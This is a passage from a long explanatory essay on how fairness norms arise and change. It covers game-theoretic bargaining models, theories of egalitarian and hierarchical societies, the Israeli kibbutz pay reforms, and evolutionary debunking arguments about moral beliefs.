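| Eight fixed neighbours | The most successful | 99.7% |
| Eight fixed neighbours | In proportion to success | 99.7% |

In the neighbour model, equal division took over in about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 under the replicator equation. In a large run of the model, it failed only when fewer than 17 of the 10,000 people began by demanding half.

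When a patch of people demanding five dimes borders people demanding four or six, those inside the patch get five dimes from each of their eight neighbours, or 40 in total. Someone just outside the patch who demands six can get at most 30, because the three neighbours across the border won't settle for four. People at the edge therefore copy those who demand five, and the patch grows. Someone who demands nine can do better for a while, with 45 dimes, so the neighbours copy that demand. But once the people demanding nine are surrounded by others doing the same, they all get nothing.

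The result depends on people tending to meet others like themselves, which may not happen. Greedy people would do best by seeking out modest ones, and a society where they could do so would look quite different. Alexander and Skyrms suggest that early humans bargained more with neighbours than with strangers. This is plausible, but the economic games played in small societies can't confirm it because the players were anonymous.

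### When people can see who belongs to which group

In the model so far, people can't tell one another apart before making a demand. In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor surveys models in which people belong to visible groups, such as sexes, races or castes, and can make different demands of different groups. In these models, people usually copy only members of their own group.

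In the society Yancy imagined, men get twice as much as women. When a man and a woman divide a cake, he demands two thirds and she demands one third. If she asks for half instead, she gets nothing, and if he asks for half, he loses a sixth of the cake. Neither gains by changing, so the convention is stable. A convention in which women get two thirds is also stable, and so is one in which both get half.

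The unequal conventions also waste nothing. In a population without groups, equal division is the only outcome where everybody's demands always fit together. Once men and women can tell each other apart, "men ask for more" coordinates their demands just as well, so equality loses that advantage. An arbitrary label would work equally well, as long as everyone can see it.

In an early model by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young, people remembered what past partners had demanded and chose the demand that would have worked best against those past demands. Two groups with meaningless labels reached equal division most often, but they also regularly reached unequal conventions. O'Connor's models reach unequal conventions with high probability under many reasonable conditions. These models assume only that people notice the categories, treat members of different categories differently and learn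 to do what benefits them.

Differences between the groups make inequality more likely. Suppose that when a bargain fails, a man still gets three tenths of a cake and a woman gets nothing. Settling for a third instead gains him only a thirtieth of a cake, but it gains her a third. Men will therefore be slower to learn to ask for little, and as a group they will more often end up with the larger share. In simulations that O'Connor describes, this can happen even if only some men have the better fallback, because women apply what they learn from those men to all men.

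Group size can matter too. If 900 people from one group and 100 from another mix at random, about 90% of a minority member's meetings are with the majority, while only about 10% of a majority member's meetings are with the minority. The minority therefore learns sooner how to deal with the other group, and it often learns to make safe, modest demands. The majority then learns to take advantage of this. The minority can gain the advantage instead when high demands bring better results on average, but an experiment with human players also found that smaller groups tended to do worse.

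Unequal conventions depend on people being unable to change groups. If people who get the smaller share could adopt the label of those who get the larger one, they would, and the population would behave as if it had no groups. O'Connor's historical example of keeping categories clear is sumptuary laws, which stopped people in oppressed groups from dressing like the privileged.

These models leave out conquest and slavery, and O'Connor says that they don't capture the history of racial domination. But they show that inequality between groups can arise without coercion. They also show why a convention can survive even when many people privately dislike it. A woman who holds out for half gets nothing from men as long as they all demand two thirds. If more than a quarter of women held out, men would do better to ask for half, but the first women to hold out would get nothing until enough others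 joined them.

### When people can leave a bad partner

In Skyrms's model, nobody produces the cake and people can't choose whom they divide it with, so the model doesn't explain why people so often think that somebody who did more work should get more. In *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber propose that people hold this view because humans evolved to cooperate in a kind of market, where they could choose their partners and leave those who treated them badly.

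Suppose Ada and Ben fish together, and each hour that either of them works brings in six fish. Ada works two hours and Ben works one, so they catch 18. How should they divide the fish?

1. Ben proposes nine each.
2. Ada could find a partner who also works two hours. They would catch 24 and get 12 each, so Ada will leave for any share below 12.
3. Ben could pair up with another person who works one hour. They would catch 12 and get 6 each, so Ben will leave for any share below 6.
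4. The only division that keeps them together is 12 for Ada and 6 for Ben, the same two-to-one ratio as their hours.

If Ada and Ben had worked equally long, the same reasoning would have given them equal shares. On this view, equality and proportionality come from the same principle, that people should get what they could expect from another fair partner. The toddlers in the tidying experiment and the meritocrats in the spectator experiments would both fit this account.

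Baumard, André and Sperber argue that evolution favoured people who really cared about dividing things fairly, because taking too much loses partners and offering too much loses fish. Someone who is fair only when it pays is likely to slip up eventually, and others will hear about it. They don't think that people make these calculations when they feel that a share is unfair.

The account depends on people being able to leave for another partner. If Ada or Ben would lose one fish by finding a new partner, then any division that gives Ada between 11 and 13 will hold. If they would lose four, Ada's share can be anywhere from 8 to 16, which includes an equal split and one that leaves Ben with only two fish. Someone who owns the only boat can take an even larger share, since the rest of the crew can only go back to fishing from the shore. Serfs and members of low castes often couldn't leave at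 all, so the theory doesn't predict that their shares would be in proportion to their work. The theory explains why people who contribute more get more, but it doesn't easily explain why many people think that someone who can't work should get a full share.

### An inborn structure with cultural weights

In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the economist Ken Binmore (2007) thinks that fairness evolved to help people choose between the many stable ways of living together. People face small versions of this problem every day, such as who goes through a door first or whose turn it is to wash up. His proposal resembles universal moral grammar in that people everywhere inherit the same way of reasoning about fairness and learn some of its inputs from their society.

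Binmore bases the inherited part of his account on John Rawls's "original position", an imagined situation in which people agree on social arrangements without knowing which position in society they will occupy. Binmore thinks that people use a rough version of it every day, and that it grew out of sharing food. Suppose Adam and Eve forage separately, and each day one of them finds eight portions while the other finds none. If they don't share, each has an even chance of going hungry. Before they know who will be lucky, both would agree to split the food four and four.

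To agree to such a deal, people only have to imagine themselves having good or bad luck. In the original position, Adam must also imagine being Eve. Binmore suggests that people got this ability from family life, because evolution leads animals to value the welfare of relatives at a fraction of their own, which is one eighth for a full cousin. Our ancestors could then have started treating some strangers as honorary relatives.

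To compare their gains, Adam and Eve need to give each person's gain a weight. Binmore calls these weights social indices and thinks that people pick them up by imitating those they admire. He argues that where no outside authority enforces the deal, the fair division gives each person a gain in proportion to their index. If Adam and Eve have 12 sacks of grain to divide and equal indices, they get six each. In a society that gives Adam an index twice as high as Eve's, the same rule gives him eight and her four.

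This could explain why fairness norms are so similar in form and so different in content. But with the right indices, the theory can fit almost any division of the grain. It becomes testable only because Binmore also predicts that everyday fairness norms in all well-established societies respond in the same way to changes in need, ability, effort and status. The 60-country spectator experiment gives this some support for performance, though less in China and India. But Binmore also predicts that people will always think it fair for high-status people to get a *smaller* share. This is hard to reconcile with rules that give more to elders, chiefs or men, and with the toddlers who looked longer when a subordinate character got more than a dominant one. Binmore leaves the argument for this prediction to his book *Natural Justice*.

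The economist Robert Sugden, who commented on Binmore's lecture, doubts that people use the original position at all. Drivers at a crossroads usually let whoever arrived first go first. They do this because they expect others to, and they think it unfair when someone doesn't, without imagining themselves as the other driver. Sugden thinks such rules spread because they are easy to learn and to apply in new situations. Binmore agrees that most norms develop gradually in this way but insists that fairness is special. Sugden's explanation seems simpler for traffic, but it has more trouble explaining why many people change their minds about a division when they learn that someone worked harder or is starving. Those people seem to be weighing reasons instead of following a single easy rule.

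### From a stable outcome to what really happened

A model of this kind can rule out some explanations that sound convincing. It can also show that a norm could arise from certain starting conditions and then last, but not that it did arise that way. Bargaining between neighbours, partner choice and Binmore's insurance deals can all lead to equal shares, so we can't infer which process was responsible from the fact that many societies share equally.

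The models also don't show whether a preference for equal shares is innate. The replicator equation applies equally well to genes that spread by reproduction over thousands of generations and to habits that spread by imitation within a lifetime. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, adds that such models explain behaviour but not the psychology behind it. Equal demands in a model, like generous offers in the ultimatum game, could come from a dislike of inequality or from fear of refusal.

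Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* models feelings about inequality directly. Selfish players care only about their own share, while fair-minded players also dislike any gap between their share and their partner's. Pairs bargain over ten units 50 times, with each player demanding 2.5, 5 or 7.5 and adjusting to what their partner has done before. Fair-minded players averaged 236 units against selfish partners and 234 against each other, while selfish players averaged 223 against fair-minded partners and 228 against each other. The fair-minded players did better because they agreed on equal shares sooner. They were also less willing to settle for a small share, so in the rare cases when the two types ended up with unequal shares, the selfish player usually got less.

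If success in bargaining determined each type's share of the next generation, the fair-minded would take over. But the model contains only two types of people and one kind of bargain. When Torsell changed the possible demands to 4, 5 and 6, their advantage almost disappeared. Torsell says the results show that a dislike of inequality *can* spread but don't predict how common it is.

The models also can't show that a norm is just. Equal shares for men and women and double shares for men are both stable, and a population can reach either one through small steps that make sense to the people taking them. This is a difficulty for the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that any distribution is just if it comes about through just steps from a just starting point. In these models, identical groups start out equal and nobody forces anyone to accept a bargain, yet one group can end up with less only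 because of the order in which people happened to learn. The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a similar worry about Nozick in 1978, using the example of a dominant group whose members each decide, for their own reasons, to trade with a minority only on very unfavourable terms. Arrow clearly expects his readers to call the outcome unjust, but that judgement needs a standard of fairness that doesn't come from the model.

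## How have societies moved between egalitarian and hierarchical norms?

In the bargaining models, a population can settle on equal or unequal shares and stay there until enough people change together. Real societies have moved in both directions, and historians and anthropologists disagree about why. A new way of making a living could reward a new kind of organisation. The people who gain from a norm could have the power to impose it, or people might be persuaded by an argument.

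These causes should leave different traces. Material pressure should push societies in the same direction even if they have different ideas and no contact with each other. A norm that rests on power should weaken when its enforcers do, and the people who lose by it should complain in private. If an argument changed the norm, opinions should shift before circumstances do, even among people who stand to lose from the change. In practice the causes mix, and the records are often too sparse to separate them.

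### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

The Stanford historian and archaeologist Ian Morris makes the boldest case for material pressure. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), he argues that how a society gets its energy largely determines whether its members value equality or hierarchy.

Morris begins with a story from his first dig in Greece, in 1982. One evening an old man called Mr. George rode past on a donkey while an old woman walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. A student asked him why his wife wasn't riding, and he replied that she didn't have a donkey. He seems to have thought the arrangement needed no defense.

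Morris thinks evolution gave all humans, including Mr. George, a sense of fairness and some other common values, and that each society works out for itself what those values require. People can agree that everyone should get their due but disagree about whether a wife should get a donkey.

Competition between societies drives shifts between egalitarian and hierarchical norms. Groups whose values suit their way of capturing energy grow and win wars, while other groups shrink or copy them. Morris's slogan for this is "each age gets the thought it needs". Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, describes how it works at each stage. Foragers keep moving, so nobody can pile up possessions, and people who dislike a would-be chief can camp somewhere else. Farmers have to stay by their fields and produce more with a division of labour, so farming societies that accepted rank did better. Fossil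 fuels made economies more dynamic, which favoured societies that dropped inherited rank and valued individual initiative.

The table gives his rough classification of what people in each age thought of inequality. The energy figures are his estimates for the most developed Western societies, in kilocalories per person per day, and include fuel, fodder and materials as well as food.

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
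|---|---|---|---|
| Energy captured | About 4,000 late in the last Ice Age | About 31,000 in the Roman Empire | About 38,000 in 1800 and 230,000 in 2000 |
| Political inequality | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Inequality of wealth | Bad | Good | Tolerable |
| Men's authority over women | Tolerable | Good | Bad |

Morris relies mainly on anthropologists who lived with foragers in the twentieth century for evidence of foragers' values. For farmers he has texts, excavated houses and graves, and studies of peasant villages, and for industrial societies he has opinion surveys. The evidence about farmers is harder to interpret because the people who wrote the texts seldom worked in the fields. Morris thinks peasants mostly accepted what he calls the Old Deal, in which some people have a duty to command and others to obey, and that they resented bad lords more than lordship. But in 1381 the English rebel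 priest John Ball challenged lordship itself by asking a crowd who had been the gentleman when Adam dug and Eve spun.

Morris also argues from his own experience in Kenya, which Pitetti (2017) retells in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. Morris and a companion arrived determined not to employ servants the way colonial anthropologists had, but they couldn't cope and hired local women to cook and fetch water. Morris takes this to show that a farming society required him to accept hierarchy. Pitetti answers that Kenya belongs to the same fossil-fuel economy as England, and that in England Morris already relied on poorly paid workers abroad whom he didn't see. The story is also clearer evidence of a change in behaviour than of a change in values, because Morris could have hired the women and still thought the arrangement unfair.

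### Does energy explain it?

The classicist Richard Seaford, one of four commentators in Morris's book, objects that classical Athens was a farming society that doesn't fit Morris's model. Poor citizens there could vote and hold office alongside rich ones. Seaford thinks Athens challenges the whole model and that Morris can't treat it as a minor qualification.

Morris replies that all scholarship simplifies, and that his three types give up some realism for clarity. He argues that trading cities such as Athens and Venice gained extra energy through commerce, which let them hold modern values early. Ranalli objects that Morris never explains how importing potash or spices would make anyone more egalitarian. Ranalli suggests that a society of merchants gives people room for ambition and needs law that citizens can hold to account, however much energy it captures. Athens also imported large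 numbers of slaves, so trade there supported both equality among citizens and extreme inequality between citizens and everyone else.

Other cases are difficult for Morris's theory too. Ranalli points out that Morris leaves out herding peoples, though warrior-herders became the ruling class in much of Eurasia. The hierarchical Samburu are also herders. The 60-country spectator experiment fits the theory poorly as well, since inequality from luck was less acceptable in Ethiopia, where most people live by farming, than in the United Kingdom, and most acceptable in heavily industrial China. Morris could reply that fossil-fuel values tolerate some inequality of wealth and that China industrialised recently, but those replies would make his theory harder to test.

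The economist Robin Hanson accepts the broad pattern but doubts that one mechanism explains all of it. In Overcoming Bias' *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, he argues that competition could plausibly have shaped the values of foragers and farmers, because both were very poor, both ages lasted hundreds of generations or more, and groups often wiped out or displaced each other. The industrial age has lasted less than a dozen generations, and few people in it have died out because of their values. Surveys show that the same people change their values as they grow richer, without more successful nations replacing others. Hanson thinks wealth brings out preferences people already had, and industrial societies are drifting back towards the values of foragers.

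The best evidence for material pressure comes from the move to farming. States with kings, nobles and forced labour arose in Mesopotamia, China, Mexico and Peru after people there took up farming. The American states had no contact with the others, so a persuasive idea can't have spread between them. But a store of grain also gives strong men something to seize and a way to feed soldiers, so the same pattern would appear if farming mostly increased the power of a few. Ranalli makes a related point about slavery, which Morris considers necessary in farming societies. Not all of them practised it, and Ranalli thinks it is essentially a power relationship.

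Seaford goes further. He suspects that Morris mistakes the ideas of ruling classes for the ideas an age needs, and that Morris's own stress on competition and efficiency reflects modern capitalism. Morris dismisses hidden manipulators as "a figment of modern academics' imaginations" and says that people learn from experience what works. He overlooks that an arrangement can work well for a landlord and badly for his tenants. Peasants who kept quiet may have agreed with the arrangement or been afraid to object.

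The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2015) raises a different objection in *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*. She distinguishes the values people hold from the values worth holding. Morris's theory is about the first kind, so it might explain why Mr. George let his wife walk, but it leaves open whether he should have.

Korsgaard also asks whether people could believe Morris's theory and still value equality. People who value equality think that others are owed it. If they came to believe that they think so only because equality helps a society burn coal and oil, they might well stop thinking that anybody is owed anything. Morris's theory requires values to hold a society together, and a value could hardly do that if nobody believed in it.

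Morris doubts that any age has the correct values. According to Ranalli, Morris holds that the Taliban's repressive values are wrong only because they are out of date. Morris also argues that farmers who had to choose a society without knowing their own place in it would choose a hierarchical one. Ranalli thinks this confuses the kind of society that outcompetes others with the kind one would want to live in. Ancient Rome, for example, lasted for centuries, but that did little for its slaves.

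### Foragers who keep their leaders down

Morris thinks foragers are equal largely because their way of life gives nobody much chance to dominate. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thought they had to work to stay equal. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* quotes his 1993 article at length. Earlier anthropologists had looked for "automatic" causes of equality, such as nomadic life or scattered food, which operate whatever people intend. Boehm objected that egalitarian societies include foragers, gardeners and herders in very different environments, so none of these causes could explain them all. These societies shared small local groups and an ethos against bossiness.

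The anthropologist Christopher Boehm used the term "reverse dominance hierarchy" for societies in which followers dominate their leaders. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, for instance, people belittle the meat a successful hunter brings home. An elder told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to see others as his inferiors, and that belittling the meat is how "we cool his heart and make him gentle."

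When mockery failed, communities sometimes killed men who tried to dominate them. Boehm collected reports of such killings, including cases among the !Kung and in Arnhem Land in Australia. The Iliaura, another Australian people, handed a quarrelsome man over to a vengeance party from a neighbouring group. In South America, the Yaruro killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders.

Boehm's cases, in which people mock good hunters and kill bullies, are good evidence that people deliberately maintain equality, since nobody would need these sanctions if poverty and mobility were enough. But the sanctions probably work because of how foragers live. Boehm notes that a community can easily kill an aspiring ruler who has no bodyguards or police. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025) analysed 666 observations of four African forager groups and identified six mechanisms that help keep them egalitarian,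 including the freedom to move camp and widespread sharing. Deliberate sanctions and material conditions therefore seem to operate together.

Power drives this equality, but many people hold that power instead of a few, and they use it to enforce a norm. The equality is also limited, because the anthropologists Boehm drew on defined egalitarian societies mainly by relations between adult men. A society they called egalitarian could still give women less say.

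Our closest ape relatives have marked hierarchies, and Boehm (2001), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, thinks that humans inherited both a tendency to dominate and a strong dislike of being dominated. If so, egalitarian and hierarchical norms could both draw on inborn dispositions. Which prevailed would depend on whether the weak could combine against the strong, and that became harder once rulers could pay soldiers.

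### Hierarchy for part of the year

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow thought that many peoples switched between equality and hierarchy every year, which would be odd if the way people get their food decided whether they live as equals. Their essay *How to change the course of human history* (The Anarchist Library) rejects the usual story, in which humans lived for most of their history in small mobile bands of twenty to forty people. *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’* (Wengrow and Graeber, 2015) begins with the grand burials and monuments that foragers left between 40,000 and 10,000 years ago. These look like signs of rank, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such peoples were simply egalitarian. The paper suggests that foragers moved consciously between hierarchy and equality.

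Their main evidence comes from anthropologists' descriptions of more recent peoples:

| People | When they gathered | When they dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Inuit (Arctic) | Winter: large shared houses and shared goods | Summer: small families under a stern patriarch |
| Nambikwara (Brazil) | Rainy season: villages whose chiefs had to persuade | Dry season: roaming bands whose chiefs gave orders |
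| Kwakiutl (Pacific coast of Canada) | Winter: noble ranks and lavish ceremonies | Summer: smaller groups with looser ranks |
| Cheyenne and Lakota (North American plains) | Buffalo hunt: police who could whip or imprison people | Rest of the year: no such force |

The seasons explain when these peoples reorganised better than they explain whether they became more or less equal. The Inuit came together and dispersed with the animals they hunted, and the plains police existed because one careless rider could scatter a herd that everybody needed. But the table shows that coming together went with more equality among the Inuit and Nambikwara, and with less among the Kwakiutl and on the plains. Tradition and deliberate choice may therefore have influenced the direction of the change.

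People can change who gives orders without changing what they think is fair. On the plains, different groups took turns at policing, and the police lost their powers when the season ended. People who accepted a whipping from one year's police could still have considered them equals, just as players obey a referee without believing that referees deserve a larger share.

Anthropologists who study African foragers have also criticised Graeber and Wengrow. Camilla Power objected that they start the story in Ice Age Europe, when humans had already lived in Africa for well over 100,000 years. She also thinks they neglect relations between women and men, and the African peoples who stay egalitarian all year. The criticism weakens any claim that alternating between equality and hierarchy was the normal human condition. It doesn't affect the narrower claim that a people can know both arrangements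 and use each in its season, since one well-documented case would be enough to show that. According to Dreamflesh, a website that covered a talk by the two, they think that asking whether a society is egalitarian or hierarchical poses a false choice.

### The kibbutzim that gave up equal pay

The Israeli kibbutzim offer much better evidence about how norms change than ancient societies, whose members can't be interviewed. Economists know when each kibbutz changed, how much money it had, and what its members told pollsters before and after.

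Young socialists founded the first kibbutz in 1910, and by 1995 there were 268 of them with about 120,000 members. Members owned nothing individually and received equal allowances whatever their job, and those who worked outside handed over their salaries. In the late 1990s, many kibbutzim began to let members keep much of their market-rate earnings. By 2004 only about 15% still shared income fully and equally. Most of the rest had adopted a "safety net" model, in which a tax on members' pay supports the old and the poorly paid.

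An accident helps to show why some kibbutzim gave up equality and others didn't. In the years before 1985, inflation made debts easy to repay, and kibbutzim borrowed heavily. Then the government introduced an anti-inflation programme, interest rates soared, and many kibbutzim had enormous debts. How much a kibbutz owed depended a good deal on when it had taken out its loans. Kibbutzim had always guaranteed each other's debts, but new rules ended that, so each had to manage with what it had left.

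In *The Limits of Equality*, Abramitzky (2007) used these differences to compare the effects of wealth and ideology. Ideology is harder to measure, so he used proxies such as votes for socialist parties and membership of Artzi, the more socialist of the two main kibbutz movements. The table shows how each factor changed the predicted chances that a kibbutz would keep equal sharing or choose the least equal model.

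| Change | Keeps equal sharing | Chooses least equal model |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth higher by one standard deviation | 13.6% → 25.8% | 56.8% → 35.6% |
| Belongs to the Artzi movement | 13.5% → 23% | 56.8% → 40.8% |
| Ideology score higher by one standard deviation | 12.1% → 19.2% | 57.6% → 43.7% |
| Socialist vote fell by 10% more | 12.1% → 4.1% | 57.6% → 73.6% |

Abramitzky concludes that wealth mattered more than ideology. Wealth alone accounts for 14% of the variation in how equal kibbutzim remained, ideology alone for 6%, and the two together for 17%. The size of a kibbutz made no detectable difference. Kibbutzim with older members remained less equal, perhaps because older members depended on the young staying.

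His explanation resembles the story of Ada and Ben, who stay together only if neither could do better elsewhere. Skilled members could earn more in the city, but they forfeited their share of the kibbutz's property if they left. That share was worth less in poorer kibbutzim, and more people left them. Over 20% of members left between 1983 and 1995, and the more educated were more likely to go. According to Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, the kibbutz Negba went fifteen years without a new member, then nearly doubled its membership after such reforms.

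The comparison of wealth and ideology has two weaknesses. Votes and movement membership are crude measures of how much members cared about equality, so the effect of ideology is probably larger than the figures suggest. The debts were also only partly a matter of luck. Kibbutzim had borrowed partly to enlarge members' apartments, so that children could live with their parents instead of sleeping in communal houses. A kibbutz that borrowed heavily for this might already have been moving away from collective life. Even so, the timing of a loan was largely accidental, so this is better evidence of material pressure than anything available about Rome or Athens.

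### Did the members change their minds?

In *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior*, Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2022) studied how changes in pay rules affected kibbutz members' opinions. They used about 14,600 survey responses from 240 kibbutzim, collected between 1993 and 2011, and compared kibbutzim that had already changed their pay rules with those that hadn't yet. Members answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

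| Members' support for | Change after the reform |
|---|---|
| Different wages for different work | +0.62 |
| Full privatisation | +0.41 |
| Extra pay for overtime | +0.26 |
| Looking after weaker members | +0.17 |
| "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs" | −0.04 (not reliably different from zero) |
| Collective ownership of personal assets, such as homes | −0.14 |

Support for overall equality fell by about 4%. The effect on support for different wages shrinks to 0.37 after allowing for trends that each kibbutz was already following. Members came to accept unequal pay while becoming more committed to protecting the weak. For many of them, equal pay was apparently a non-basic judgment in Sen's sense, resting on something like a belief in mutual support.

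Opinions in the kibbutzim started to shift about two years before the pay rules changed, roughly as long as the debates lasted, which is what one would expect if arguments were changing minds. A change needed 75% of the votes at a meeting that two thirds of members attended, so many kibbutzim voted more than once, and some opponents went to court. Opinions shifted further once the new rules were in force, perhaps because members saw their neighbours working harder and living standards rising. Abramitzky and Lavy (2014), in *How Responsive Is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistributive Policies*, found that students in kibbutzim that reformed earlier invested more in their education.

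Some kibbutz members had argued that equal pay was unfair. One complained that "you can work hard and get nothing while others don't work hard", and another called the kibbutz a "paradise for parasites". They were appealing to proportionality, as the toddlers in the tidying experiment seemed to do. Members had made this argument before the 1990s, but by then the kibbutzim were in debt, the founders' idealism had faded, and a high-tech boom had made city jobs more attractive.

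Simple self-interest doesn't explain the shift in opinion very well. Older and less educated members stood to lose from market wages, at least compared with their neighbours, but their support for market wages rose about as much as everyone else's. But the surveys were anonymous, so Abramitzky and colleagues couldn't follow individuals over time. Part of the later shift could have come from people who disliked the new rules leaving and people who liked them moving in, though this is less likely to explain the change during the debates.

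Power also played a part, even though members voted. Skilled young people could leave and older ones mostly couldn't, so the threat of leaving gave the young more influence than their votes did. The Forward's *Why the idea of an egalitarian kibbutz was always a myth* points out that the kibbutzim had also screened who could join, so their equality had always depended on controlling membership.

Debt and better-paid jobs elsewhere seem to have determined which kibbutzim reformed pay, while members' arguments and remaining ideals influenced how much equality they kept. It is harder to know what the reforms meant to the people who voted for them. One veteran who opposed them complained that "they have stolen the kibbutz away from me", but an older member who supported them might have come to think unequal pay fairer, or might only have wanted the children to stay on the kibbutz.

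## Does the origin of a fairness belief show whether it is true?

When the kibbutzim debated pay, each side could have dismissed the other's view by pointing to its origin. Supporters of equal pay could say that their opponents thought unequal pay fair only because the debts had made it convenient. The opponents could answer that the veterans believed in equal pay only because socialist youth movements had taught them to. Even if both explanations were correct, they would not show that either side was wrong about pay.

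The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is true or false simply from where it came from. A child may believe that the earth goes round the sun because a cartoon character said so, but the belief is still true. A belief's origin can also be a good ground for it, however. In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it. Silva (2016) adds that learning a belief's origin can strengthen it, as when someone learns that their belief was caused by the fact they believe.

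An origin counts against a belief when the cause has nothing to do with the truth. Suppose a thermometer reads 18 degrees and you discover that its needle has been stuck there for years. The room may well be at 18 degrees, but the thermometer would have shown that number in any weather, so you can no longer rely on it. A debunking argument treats a moral belief like the stuck needle:

1. Some cause explains why people hold the belief.
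2. That cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The people have no other good grounds for the belief.
4. So they aren't justified in holding it.

Premise 2 is much harder to check for fairness than for a thermometer, where we can simply imagine the room getting colder. Many philosophers think that basic moral truths, like those of arithmetic, couldn't have been otherwise. On this view, if it is fair for people with equal claims to get equal shares, it could never have been unfair, and it is unclear how to work out what people would have believed if it were. Debunkers therefore often use a looser premise, that a belief's cause gives us no reason to expect the belief to be true.

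### If we evolved to think so

The philosopher Sharon Street makes the best-known debunking argument from evolution in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. Moral realism is one form of this view.

Street begins by claiming that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Almost everyone thinks that if someone has treated you well, you have a reason to treat them well in return, and hardly anyone thinks you have a reason to harm them. Creatures that returned favours would have received more help, and left more offspring, than creatures that attacked their helpers. Judgments about fair shares could have a similar history, if people who divided a catch in proportion to each person's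 work kept the best fishing partners.

Street thinks that selection shaped simple tendencies rather than fully formed judgments. One example is a pull towards returning help, which chimpanzees seem to feel too. Our ancestors later put such tendencies into words and reflected on them, and people can reject a tendency after thinking about it. But Street argues that if the tendencies had been very different, our judgments would have been too. If humans had evolved to be more like social insects, they might have valued their own survival only when it was useful to the community, and they could easily have found it fair for a worker to get nothing.

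Realists then have to say how selection relates to the independent truth about fairness. If the two are unrelated, selection has pushed our beliefs around as wind and tides push a boat bound for Bermuda, which would get there only by luck. Most of our value judgments would then probably be wrong, which Street considers too far-fetched to accept.

Realists might reply that people can correct for the influence of selection, since they often notice and correct their biases. Street answers that we can only examine one value judgment by relying on others. Someone who stops believing that everyone should get the same dose of insulin after thinking about diabetics relies on the judgment that everyone's health matters, and selection may have shaped that judgment too. If selection has distorted all our value judgments, then reflection only compares distorted judgments with each other.

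Realists can instead say that natural selection led us towards the truth. On this view, being able to tell what was fair helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that competes with another. On the rival account, a value judgment works rather like the reflex that pulls your hand off a hot surface, by connecting a situation with a useful response. People who gave Ada 12 of the 18 fish kept her as a partner, and they would have kept her whether or not 12 was the fair number.

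Street thinks the rival to the tracking account is simpler, because it doesn't need independent moral truths, and clearer about how selection shaped our moral judgments. An animal that fails to notice a predator gets eaten, but it's hard to see how failing to notice a moral truth would harm it. She also thinks the rival explains more. People tend to think that outsiders deserve less, and selection could easily have favoured this. If the many people who reject this idea are right, the tendency can't come from our ancestors seeing a moral truth, as the tracking account would require.

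Street rejects realism, but she doesn't conclude that equal shares are unfair or that nobody can know what is fair. On the view she prefers, truths about value depend on our evaluative attitudes, for instance on which judgments we would keep after making them fit together as well as possible. If she is right, it is unsurprising that creatures with our evolutionary history hold many true beliefs about value.

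Her argument explicitly assumes that the evolutionary story is roughly right, and fairness is a harder case for her than love for one's children. Selection plausibly left us with a readiness to return favours and to resent getting less than others. There is far less evidence that it gave us the belief that men and women should get equal shares, which many societies have rejected. A realist about fairness could therefore question how much selection shaped that belief.

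### Can realists explain why our beliefs would be true?

Some realists defend the tracking account, on which natural selection favoured true moral beliefs. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it fail. The account is most plausible if facts about fairness are ordinary natural facts. For example, if a fair share is simply the share a person could expect from another willing partner, people who misjudged it would have lost partners, so selection would have favoured judging it correctly.

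Street thinks views of this kind only postpone the problem. Zaire would say that a fair share is whatever satisfies hunger, and we can choose between the two definitions only by using our judgments about fairness, whose reliability is in question. Timothy Williamson replies to a similar criticism from Street in *Good as Usual* (2025). Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, objects that even if we know many mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, that doesn't settle what to do. A man could know that his double share had the property that "unfair" refers to, and still wonder whether to take it.

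David Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, tries to answer the challenge without relying on tracking. He thinks its strongest form is to explain why our beliefs about value match the independent truths. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), we usually explain a match between two sets of facts by saying that one causes the other or consists in it. Enoch's kind of realist can say neither, but a third factor might be responsible for both the beliefs and the truths. Similarly, two clocks can show the same time without affecting each other, because the same person set them.

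Enoch's third factor is survival:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection has pushed us towards value judgments that promote survival.
3. So our value judgments tend to favour things that really are good, even though the truths about value never caused us to make them.

A version for fairness could start by assuming that lasting cooperation is good. Selection favoured people whose sense of fairness helped them cooperate, so their judgments would tend to support something that really is good.

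The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes what he has to show, because "survival is good" is itself a value judgment. It is also the kind of judgment that selection would have given us whether or not it was true. If we doubt all such judgments, we can't use one to restore confidence in the rest.

His defenders can reply that this standard would rule out almost everything we know. Nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without looking at something, and the theory of evolution rests on observations. We accept this circularity for our senses, so it is unclear why value judgments should meet a stricter test. I think this is a good reply to someone who doubts every value judgment at once, but it is much less helpful in a dispute about fairness, because both sides can use the same method. A member of the tribe that divides food by rank could assume that social order is good, and add that groups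 with a clear ranking kept order and survived. It would seem to follow that judgments in favour of rank are mostly right.

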